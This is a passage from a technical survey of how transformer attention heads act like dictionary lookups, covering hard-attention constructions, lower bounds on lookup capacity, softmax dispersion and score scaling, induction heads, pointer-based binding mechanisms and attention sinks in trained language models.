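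This shortcut requires hard attention, which puts all the weight on the best-scoring position. Softmax needs every score, and Tzamos doesn't know whether it could be computed exactly at the same speed. The post suggests approximating it by retrieving only the few best-scoring keys. It reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

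Percepta compiled the weights instead of training them. The post is not very clear about this, because it says the model "learns an interpreter" but also mentions the "compilation machinery" that generated the weights. Readers in the Hacker News thread *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026) noticed that the post gave no training details, and two concluded that Percepta had calculated the weights directly. Another pointed out that training would be difficult, because hard attention, like a dictionary, provides no gradient for improving queries and keys. The model shows that a transformer can hold an interpreter made of lookups, but it isn't evidence that training would produce one.

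### A default answer when nothing matches

The Turing machines that Bates compiles into transformers may visit a tape cell they have never written to, so some lookups have no match.

The library compares addresses in binary and scores them by the number of matching bits. For a machine limited to 100 steps, an address has seven bits, so a full match scores 7 and the closest wrong address scores 6. Bates multiplies the scores by 9,999, so every wrong address's weight rounds to zero whenever the right address is present. If the right address were absent, the addresses that score 6 would share all the weight, and the head would return the contents of the wrong cells.

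The library therefore adds a null key, with a null value as the default answer. This works if the null key scores between the full match and the best partial match, say 6.5. It then loses to a correct address and beats all the others. The transformer still finds an entry every time, but one of them is reserved for misses. (Trained models often have something loosely similar, an attention sink, although nobody designs it in.)

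Reading one cell of the tape takes ten attention layers. One checks whether the machine has written to the cell before. Seven more find the step of the most recent write, each determining one bit of the step number, and another fetches the symbol written at that step. The remaining layer reads the original tape. Feed-forward layers then select the last symbol written. If there is none, they select the original symbol, or a blank if the cell was not on the original tape.

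### How large a transformer must be to use a table

Theorists can also set lookup as a task for a transformer. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)* (Strobl, Angluin and Frank, 2025), the input lists $n$ keys with their values and ends with a target key, and the model must output the matching value. The difficulty depends on how the list is laid out.

Exact lookup is easy if each key shares a position with its value. One layer with one head is enough, using four numbers per position, two to place the key on a circle and two to do the same for the value. The precision of those numbers has to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. The same size also works if the keys are in a fixed order, because the model can then compute each key from the position.

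The difficult case is a shuffled list with each value in the position after its key, such as "cat 2 dog 10 tiger 5". Nothing at the position of the 10 indicates that it belongs to "dog". Strobl and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every such query correctly only if

$$h\,d\,p \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}\, n \log_2 n$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $d$ the number of components in the vector at each position and $p$ the number of bits in each component. With one head and 16-bit numbers, a table of 1,000 entries needs vectors of at least 208 components, and a table of a million entries needs about 415,000.

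The proof recasts the task as a communication problem. Alice knows the list of values, and Bob knows the list of keys. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the value for key 0. Alice doesn't know where key 0 is in Bob's list, so her message has to specify all $n$ values, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. A one-layer transformer that solved the task would let Alice send only $3hdp$ bits, so $3hdp$ must be at least $n \log_2 n$.

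A second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer can copy each key into the position of its value, and the second can then do the lookup, so seven components per position are enough for a table of any size. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) also uses two attention layers for each memory read, one to match the address and one to retrieve the value. The dictionary analogy omits the copying step because a dictionary already stores each key with its value.

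Strobl and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with hard attention, however large, can handle the difficult layout for tables of four or more entries. A softmax layer can do it with $2n+2$ components. It uses its attention weights to pack the whole input into a single vector, and a large feed-forward network then finds the answer, so the attention head itself doesn't perform the lookup.

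They also trained small transformers on these tasks. With 100 keys, each in the same position as its value, the pairs in shuffled order, and eight components per key and per value, the best of five runs reached 100% accuracy. The average was only 25%, so most runs failed. With two components, which are enough in theory, the best run reached 8%. In the difficult layout, with 20 keys and 16 components, the best run reached 27% with one layer and 99.9% with two. Training was least successful where the theory requires large models, but it also often failed to find small solutions that exist.

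### Hard attention as an assumption

Many proofs about transformers replace the softmax with hard attention, which requires a rule for tied scores. Suppose the scores are 5, 9, 9 and 2, and the values are 10, 20, 60 and 5. Leftmost hard attention returns 20, rightmost returns 60, and average returns 40. Rightmost hard attention suits a program that updates its variables, because the last match holds the variable's latest value.

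The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives average hard attention from the softmax by dividing all the scores by a temperature and letting it shrink to zero. A real model can't have a temperature of zero, so a proof that uses hard attention applies to softmax models only if some positive temperature is low enough. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose that temperature based on the smallest gap between the best score and the others. If that gap shrinks as the text gets longer, as it does for addresses on a circle, the temperature has to fall too.

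### Why trained heads blur in long texts

Training doesn't usually produce the gaps that hand-built lookups have. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show what follows from this when the text gets longer. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. At the usual temperature, every weight lies between

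$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ cannot exceed a fixed limit, every weight approaches zero as $n$ grows, including the weight on the right answer. The researchers call this dispersion. They prove that the limit exists for any transformer that has a finite vocabulary and layers that compute continuous functions, because a finite set of input vectors can produce only a bounded range of queries and keys.

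The parabolic code avoids this result by using keys that grow without limit, and the 32-bit construction avoids it through rounding. Rotary position encoding doesn't avoid it, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged, so the scores stay bounded.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread $\delta$ in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. According to the gap formula, a head with the average spread can put at most 7% of its weight on one of 4,000 positions, and a head with the widest spread can put at most 99.8%. So most heads could not have selected a single token from the whole file, but the sharpest could have come very close, and some trained heads do behave much like lookups.

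A wide spread of attention scores requires large weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ or large input vectors. Training may not produce such a spread, because errors in the data discourage extreme scores and the gradient shrinks once the softmax is sharp enough for the training texts.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested its accuracy on larger sets without further training.

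| Items in the set | Accuracy | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The adaptive temperature in the last column sharpens the softmax when the weights are too spread out. The improvement is small, though statistically significant on the larger sets. One reason it is small is that the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score in larger sets, and sharpening can then make the answer worse. To work as a lookup, a head has to give the right key the highest score and leave a large gap between it and the other keys.

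### Rescaling the scores with length

If longer texts require larger gaps, one remedy is to multiply the scores by a number that grows with $n$, such as $\ln n$. A gap of $g$ then becomes $g \ln n$, so each losing exponential is at most $n^{-g}$ times the winning one, and together they total at most about $n^{1-g}$ times it. If $g$ is greater than 1, this total shrinks as the text gets longer, and the lookup gets sharper. With a gap of 2 and 1,000 positions, the best position gets at least 99.9% of the weight. If all the other original scores are less than 1 below the best, the weight still spreads out.

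Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, tried this scaling in machine translation. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same distribution of lengths. It helped significantly when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences were longer, as one would expect if dispersion was part of the problem.

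Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, applied this idea to language models by multiplying the scores by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own value of $s$. Models with this change reduced their loss faster during pretraining and did better on long texts and at retrieving key information. Adding it partway through or after pretraining also helped with longer texts, but less than including it from the start.

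Attention can be sharpened too much. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which all tokens collapse towards one direction if the multiplier grows too slowly, and each token attends only to itself if it grows too quickly, so no information moves between tokens. In this model, the boundary between the two outcomes is growth at the rate of $\ln n$.

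But the right rate depends on how the scores are distributed, as Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show. They count the positions $N(t)$ whose scores are within $t$ of the best, including the best itself, and find the largest value of

$$\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

The multiplier has to grow at the same rate as this quantity. If every other score is exactly $g$ below the best, the quantity equals $\ln n / g$, which gives the logarithmic rule. For the parabolic code, it is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, at any length, because only two neighbours score within 1 of the best. The multiplier for that code therefore doesn't need to grow with the memory.

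Their experiments also don't support a single rule. They tested Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than the 8,192-token maximum used in its training, and its predictions were best when the multiplier grew roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model that could learn a separate multiplier for each length, and those multipliers grew more like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

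*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give positions a weight of exactly zero, and adds a scaling that depends on the context. It reports consistent improvements over Nakanishi's method across a range of tasks.

### Training a transformer with real dictionaries

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) goes further and replaces the softmax with a dictionary lookup. Each head reduces its query and each key to a list of 64 plus and minus signs. It then finds the most recent earlier position whose key has exactly the same signs as the query and returns the value stored there. If no key matches, the lookup fails and the head returns zeros, which add nothing to the residual stream.

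Such a model can't require exact matches at the start of training. Two random lists of 64 signs almost never agree, so nearly every head would return zeros and the model would learn very little. Brösamle starts with a soft version of matching that also gives weight to partial matches, then gradually tightens it until only exact matches count.

The largest of these language models had 834 million parameters. At the larger sizes, they predicted text about as well as softmax transformers slightly more than half their size. They were worse than softmax transformers at finding a single fact in a long text, but at long distances they beat gated DeltaNet, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Their advantage is that a head needs only one dictionary lookup per new token, however long the text is, and the dictionaries can be stored in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics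 card.

If softmax heads were doing little more than exact lookups, replacing them with dictionaries should have hurt performance less than it did. But Brösamle found shortcomings in the training method and calls it a first attempt, so the training, rather than the dictionaries, may account for some of the drop.

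## Lookup behaviour found in trained language models

Training can produce attention heads that behave like lookups without anyone designing them. The best evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal computation and record how its answers change. An ablation removes heads, usually by setting their outputs to zero. If accuracy falls much further than when researchers remove the same number of other heads, the model was relying on the removed heads. Activation patching copies a vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, as Dinh and colleagues did with keys and values. If the pair of prompts is well chosen, the new answer shows what kind of information the vector carried.

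### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found the best-known example in 2021, in their two-layer transformers. An induction head continues a text by repeating whatever followed the present token last time. Suppose a story mentions the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a page later the text reaches "D" again. The model completes the name as follows:

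1. In an earlier layer, a head at every position attends to the position just before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The position of "urs" now carries a mark that means "preceded by D".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these marks, so the key at "urs" stands for "D".
3. At the second "D", the head computes its query from the token "D" itself. The best-scoring key is the one at the first "urs".
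4. The value at that position carries "urs", and the head's output makes "urs" more likely as the next token.

Once the model has written "urs", the same two heads find "ley". In effect, the earlier head has built a table with one row per position:

| Position | Key (the token before) | Value (the token itself) |
|---|---|---|
| "D" | "Mr" | "D" |
| "urs" | "D" | "urs" |
| "ley" | "urs" | "ley" |

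This is the same copying step that Strobl and colleagues needed for lists in which each value comes after its key. It is also why induction heads appeared in two-layer models but not one-layer models. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds very little to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "look-up tables" for one-layer models, whose weights store fixed statistics about which tokens go together. They thought two-layer models were more like a program running an algorithm. An induction head's table comes from the input text, so it should work even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. To check this, they gave the model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

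Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the next one (copying). They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In models of every size with at least two layers, most in-context learning appeared during the same short period of training as the induction heads, and changes to the architecture that shifted when one appeared also shifted the other.

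Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models as well, partly by matching tokens that are similar but not identical. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Researchers have since studied induction in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the level of individual features.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) adds evidence from removing attention heads in models of up to 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token. In every model, a group of three to six heads was necessary for induction. In one test, Xu hid a random pair of tokens in filler and then repeated the first of the pair. A 124-million-parameter model completed the pair 16.1% of the time. This fell to 0.85% when Xu removed six heads, but only to 10.6% when the six were chosen at random from the same layers. Only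 three of the six heads in the group were induction heads, and removing any one of those three lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The three models at the billion-parameter scale got at most 5% right even with all their heads intact, so their results are weaker evidence of how much they rely on these heads in ordinary text.

Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model must recall a secret code given earlier in the text. Removing four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer made no difference. The four heads that mattered put an average of only 14% to 27% of their attention weight on the code, so their scores fell well short of the gap that an exact lookup needs. But a typical other position got only about 0.3%, and the four heads' contributions added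 up, so the model returned the right code most of the time even though none of these heads came close to selecting it alone.

### When one key has several matches

A dictionary has one value per key, but a text can contain "the" a hundred times with a different noun after each. A simple induction head would attend to all of those nouns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) investigates how models choose among them. One of its prompts mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate bridge in San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and stops after "San". In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio".

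For a stricter test, Saanum and colleagues shuffled a small set of random tokens into several fixed orders and joined these together. The token "c" might be followed by "a" in one order and by "b" in another, so the model also had to use the tokens before "c" to predict the next one. When they removed all the induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

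To find where the context came from, they removed a single head that attends to the previous token in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right context. The earlier head must therefore have been passing on more than the identity of the previous token. It could do this because the residual stream at that token already held information about the tokens before it. In the analogy, the key in these lookups is something like "c, in the second order", which gives a unique match where "c" alone would not.

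### Choosing the letter of an answer

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads in terms of lookup in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads each. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D and studied how it turns a correct answer into the correct letter. A 7-billion-parameter version did little better than chance when it had to give the letter, though it did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answer.

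Of Chinchilla's thousands of components, 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct answer's letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a different question, the model mostly gave the correct letter for that other question. Some of the 32 heads, which the researchers called Correct Letter heads, attend from the last position in the prompt to the correct answer's label and make that letter more likely.

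A Correct Letter head cannot search for a label marked "correct", because each label comes before the text of its answer and the causal mask keeps information about that text out of the label's key. Lieberum and colleagues propose that other heads, which they call content gatherers, first move information from the text of the correct answer to the last position. The query computed there stands for something like "second item", and the keys at the labels stand for "first item", "second item" and so on. Their pseudocode for the head is a lookup with hard attention, which finds the position whose item number has the largest dot product with the query, reads the letter there and raises that letter's score.

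Each query and key in these heads has 128 numbers, but three directions are enough for this task. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query and the average key, kept only three directions, and computed the attention from those. Patching in this reduced attention worked as well as patching in the full version. The keys for the four labels formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, which is how four equally distinct items fit into three dimensions. Queries for a given answer pointed towards the cluster of matching keys, though less cleanly. So the fourth and fifth claims of the lookup picture, that matching queries and keys are alike and that both have a meaning people can recognise, hold fairly well on these questions.

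The account did less well when the researchers changed the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The model did the task badly even without patching, and the Correct Letter heads seemed hardly to attend to the numbers |

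The loss measures how badly the model predicts the right label. If the keys contained only item numbers, new labels would not have mattered. The keys seem to combine a general "second item" feature with something specific to the letter B. Lieberum and colleagues accept that the names in their pseudocode are only a first approximation. Some of the other heads that help with the answer don't perform anything like a lookup. One group attends about equally to all four letters, and another attends mostly to the same letter whatever the answer is.

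### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Correct Letter heads use the result of one search to guide another. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate version of this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, then asked the models what one character believes a container holds. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but if neither character can see what the other does, the right answer when asked what she believes the bottle contains is "unknown".

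In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the model will need the payload. A query computed from the pointer matches the key computed from the address, so attention brings the payload to the later token. An induction head needs only one copy, because the current token itself supplies the query.

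The reference information in these stories is mostly about order. It records whether a character, a container or a drink was the first or second of its kind. To answer the question about Carla and the cup, the model performs two lookbacks in a row:

| | Pointer, at the end of the prompt | Address, at "coffee" | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Second character, second container | Second character, second container | "Second drink" |
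| Answer lookback | "Second drink" | "Second drink" | "coffee" |

The first lookback retrieves the pointer that the second one uses, much as a program can fetch a memory address and then read what is stored there.

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla and the cup came first and the cup contained tea. They copied the vector at the last token of this prompt into the model's run on the original story. The model would output "tea" if the vector contained the answer, and "beer", which is wrong for both prompts, if it contained a pointer to the first drink. Llama-3-70B-Instruct consistently output "beer" when they copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 test cases when they copied it at layers after 56. The "beer" result is good evidence for a pointer, because it is hard to see why else the model would produce that answer.

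A second experiment tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same source. The researchers swapped the order information at the characters and containers. This alone had little effect on the answer, as expected if the pointer and the address both changed and so still matched. They then repeated the swap but held the vectors at the drinks fixed, which left the old addresses in place. The new pointer now matched the other drink's address, and the model answered with the other drink. The effect appeared when they patched layers 20 to 34.

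In other stories, one character could see what the other was doing. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback that connects the two characters, but they could not establish exactly what its payload is.

"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" suggests that lookbacks are useful because a decoder reads a story before it reads the question. It cannot work out the answer to every possible question in advance, but it can store addresses alongside information that might be needed. The models can also report a failed lookup, since the instructions tell them to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. But the pseudocode for the two lookbacks has no branch for that case, so it doesn't explain how a model reaches that answer.

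The experiments on the other two models gave broadly the same results. But Prakash and colleagues had chosen models that answered over 80% of these questions correctly, and many other models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, did not reach that level. On a benchmark with more varied stories, preliminary tests on Llama-3-70B-Instruct found pointers and payloads in similar layers but in different directions of the residual stream. The model seems to repeat the procedure with different internal representations.

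*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a pointer in a model that answers questions about images. Patching the vector at the colon that ends the prompt redirected the model's answer in up to 78.6% of cases, with the largest effect in layer 24. The pointer began at an earlier word, but between that word and the colon, patching any single token changed nothing. The information is apparently spread over several tokens along the way, so a pointer may not always have a single location.

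### Three ways to find the same entry

A pointer that encodes "second" works well for a story with two drinks. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on up to 20 groups of related items and found three mechanisms working together. The positional mechanism finds a group by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism finds it by the item named in the question, as a dictionary would. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

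To tell these mechanisms apart, the researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each predicts a different answer. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the run on the second prompt into the run on the original.

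| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | "pie" | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. If the question is "Who loves tea?", no key at "Tim" can contain the word "tea", because "tea" comes later. But the position of "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim". The model fetches this pointer and then uses it to find the name, so it does not need to have the answer already.

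Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked that the copied vector contained a pointer rather than the answer. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not appear in the original prompt. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer, after the model had retrieved the answer.

The three mechanisms differ in how sharply they pick out an entry. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour a single group, while the positional mechanism also favours the groups nearby. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combination with a simple formula for the score of group $i$:

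$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on that group's place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to only one group. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the width to patching results from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, covering all 8,000 combinations of the three positions in lists of 20 groups. They compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on combinations they had held back, using a measure that equals 1 when the two agree perfectly. Each group had three items, and the results depended on which one the model was asked for.

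| Formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The combined formula averages 0.95. An exact positional lookup, previously the prevailing account, averages 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The reflexive term matters most when the answer is the first item in its group, as the causal mask would suggest, and the lexical term matters most when the answer is the last item.

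The positional mechanism is reliable at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it accounts for only about 20% of the answers after patching, and many of the others come from neighbouring groups. Its reliability there falls as the number of groups grows. Text length matters less. Padding short lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list changed the results only slightly. With 10,000 tokens of filler, though, the positional signal nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this might be why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

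They also tested what happens when a pointer has no match. If the copied vector pointed to a name or an item that did not appear in the original prompt, the model relied on the positional mechanism alone. It then returned an entry from around that position, which could easily be wrong, rather than a miss.

How much a model relies on each mechanism depends partly on how it encodes position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all thirteen models that use the same kind of rotary encoding in every layer. The other nine vary the encoding from layer to layer, as many newer designs do, and in each of them either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common. The positional share ranged from 65% in the largest Qwen2.5 model to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

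These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that shared their training settings. Restricting half of the layers to a short window of text did not make retrieval less positional. Also removing the rotary encoding from the other layers, which can attend to the whole text, lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Models with both changes were better at finding several targets in a long text but worse at telling similar keys apart. Using the lookup analogy to predict a model's mistakes therefore requires knowing what its keys contain, because a model that retrieves by position will tend to confuse neighbouring items, while one that retrieves by content will tend to confuse similar ones.

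### The lookup as the work of a circuit

In almost all of these cases, earlier layers build the table that a later head reads. The exception is the secret-code task, where the four heads were in the first layer and presumably recognised the codes by their tokens. Most of the computation described here prepares the keys and the query before attention compares them, and the lookup analogy leaves out this preparation. The lookup is therefore usually performed by a circuit, a group of heads and other components that work together.

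Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how language models handle facts that change partway through a prompt. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the contents of R and S, and the model must then answer what is in R. When Oh and Demberg patched residual-stream vectors in Gemma and Llama models, they found little sign of the update a programmer would make to the table at the swap. Information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes had most of its effect after the swap. The models seem to leave the original entries unchanged and work out which one to read when the question comes.

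In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Some heads in this circuit pass on information about the swap, some determine which entry to read, and others retrieve the object. To test the heads that determine which entry to read, Oh and Demberg replaced only their attention weights with those from a prompt whose answer was in the first entry instead of the second. This raised the score of "rabbit", the object in the first entry of the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control, they took the weights from a prompt that had different objects but needed the same entry. The score of that prompt's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26, so these weights carry the location of the answer and very little of its content.

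The information a model stores is less neatly separated than the rows of a table. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts about two objects, each with a real colour and a different colour in a painting. The first object's colours were only slightly easier to read out from a model's internal vectors at that object than the other object's colours were. This advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that models retrieve such facts from where the text stated them and do not keep them in a separate slot for each object.

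Which heads make up a circuit can also vary between training runs. Xu trained the small secret-code model six times, changing only the random seed, and it learned the task every time. In one run, the four first-layer heads did nearly all the retrieval, and the model still got 94% right after Xu removed every head in its last two layers. In another run, the model also depended on four heads in those last two layers. Both models look up the code, but knowing this doesn't tell a researcher which heads to examine.

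## Heads that find nothing or average many positions

A softmax head's weights must sum to 1, so it can only imitate a failed lookup. For example, when the current token is new to the text, an induction head puts most of its weight on the first token, which has a small value vector. The first token then acts as an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the attention weight but contributes little content.

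### Deleting the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to run indefinitely without filling up memory. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent keys and values in the cache, failed badly. When Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

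Deleting a position with almost no content can do damage because the remaining positions take over its weight. Suppose a head's first position has a value of zero and a score 7 points above those of 99 other positions, which all tie. The first position gets 91.7% of the weight, so the output is 8.3% of the average of the other values. If the first position is deleted from the cache, the other 99 share the full weight, and the output becomes 12 times as large. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token in all but its first two layers, so deleting it changes the output of many heads at once.

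The calculation also shows that a sink only approximates a miss, because the output still includes some of the other positions' values. Their share of the weight grows with the length of the text. With 999 other positions instead of 99 and the same gap of 7, they get 48% of the weight.

According to Xiao and colleagues, the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them, whereas a token in the middle of the text is unavailable to those before it. They also trained small models with a dedicated sink, a learned vector at the start of every training text, similar to the null key that Bates added by hand. With that sink and the latest 1,023 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 18.01. An ordinary model's perplexity was 18.49 with one initial token kept in the cache and 18.05 with two.

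Another remedy is to change the softmax so that its weights can sum to less than 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The extra 1 has the same effect as an entry whose key and value are all zeros. If every real score is far below zero, nearly all the weight goes to this imaginary entry and the head returns a vector close to zero. But the model that Xiao and colleagues trained this way still used its first tokens as sinks to some extent. Its perplexity was 19.90 with one of those tokens in the cache and 18.01 with four.

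### How many heads have a sink

Sinks are more common in larger models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues ran 170 prompts through three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention weight on average.

| Model | Attention heads | Share with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
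| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

A head with an average of 80% may still be useful, because it may be very active on the few tokens it responds to. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that begins the text. Among the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's was the shortest. They compare the head to an if-else statement. In lookup terms, the head has one key it responds to and a default entry for everything else.

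They argue that sinks help because attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they left out the marker at the start. But a model trained with this marker works badly without it. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

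Their training experiments are better evidence that sinks are linked to long texts. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, although all the models reached similar losses.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also find in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the length of the training texts matters, but they explain it differently. They think sinks bias certain heads towards nearby tokens, which carry the local structure of a sentence.

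Sinks can also occur later in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks of this kind in 11 model families. They appear mainly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

### How the first token gets its special key

A sink needs a key that scores well with very different queries, whatever word the text begins with. Sun and colleagues traced how Llama and Qwen models produce such a key.

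The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. In Llama 2 7B, this pushes its vector in a particular direction, which causes an early feed-forward layer to add enormous numbers to a few components of the residual stream. Most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before each layer, so these few components dominate and everything specific to the word almost vanishes. The key computed from this vector is therefore nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that score highly with it by default. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced these huge numbers when placed first, but rarely did so later in a text.

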